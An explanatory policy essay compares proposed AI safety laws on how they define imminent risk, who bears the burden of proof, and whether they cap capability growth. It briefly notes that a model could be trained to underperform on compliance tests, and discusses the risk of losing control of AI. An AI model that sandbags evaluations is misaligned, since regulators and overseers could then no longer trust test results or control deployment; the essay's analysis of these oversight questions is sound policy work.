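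The draft defines the size of the harm precisely but its likelihood only vaguely. "Imminent" usually describes how soon something will happen, not how likely it is. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in about four years, once criminals have learned to use it, and another has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe next week. The first is far more dangerous, but a court might find that only the second poses an imminent risk, or that neither does.

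The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This wording could help the first model's opponents, because the risk is present today even if the deaths are years away. But on that reading, almost any material risk would be imminent, making the word "imminent" redundant. A judge who assumes that Congress chose the word for a reason may well require that the catastrophe itself be about to happen.

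In Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to consider an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

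There is a reasonable argument for making the government go to court, because an administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it dislikes, and an independent judge is a good defence against that. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being a target. But a judge who has no technical staff, and who may not defer to anyone who does, would struggle to assess a risk that experts disagree about. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts that override state law.

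The burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. Suppose a judge thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a model's risk is above the legal limit. If the standard is "more likely than not", the judge will stop the model whichever side has the burden. But if the side with the burden has to make the judge 90% sure, the outcome depends on which side that is. A developer that had to prove the risk was below the limit wouldn't get a permit, and a government that had to prove it was above the limit wouldn't get an order to stop the model.

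The next table shows what each law or proposal would do with a model whose risk nobody can estimate.

| Law or proposal | Who decides how much risk is too much | If nobody can estimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The model goes ahead if the company's framework allows it |
| EU code of practice | The company, which has to justify its criteria | The company applies its own criteria, and the Commission can object |
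| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed assessor, or the commerce secretary in an emergency | The model goes ahead unless the secretary can justify an order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | The model goes ahead unless the government persuades the court |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, through its standards | The result depends on what the standards require |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | The developer may not get approval to release the model |

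None of the state laws, the European code or the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, and published accounts of the other three proposals mention none. Legislators have set thresholds of 50 people, $1 billion and 10^26 operations, which a court can count or estimate after the fact. But they have described the acceptable likelihood in words, or let a company or an official choose it.

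### A limit on speed

The SAFE AI Act draft would also allow limits on how companies develop AI, which differ from both a ban on a system and a cap on its risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Center could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

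The fullest case for such limits is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The legislation would also set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of frontier AI generally. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

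Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to a ban that treats careful and careless developers alike, but not to a probability cap, which rewards safer systems. The promise to stop is less reassuring because it leaves the decision to a company that gains from continuing.

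A speed limit would give safety researchers more time. Suppose inspectors measure a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, and the best model can do a job that takes a person eight hours. If that length doubles every three months, models will be doing jobs that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) in two years. If the law allows only one doubling every six months, it will take four. Inspectors can check compliance with tests, without estimating the chance of catastrophe, although a developer might train a model to underperform on them.

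The extra two years reduce the danger only if people use them well. If researchers would otherwise have a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and the added time lets them fix half the problems that could cause this, the risk falls to about 5%. If they learn nothing, they face the same danger two years later. The danger might even grow if a less careful rival abroad catches up in the meantime.

A single company can't slow the field much. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

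A law would bind every American developer, but it would take time to come into force. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the act passed, while most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every three months, it would grow 64-fold in that time.
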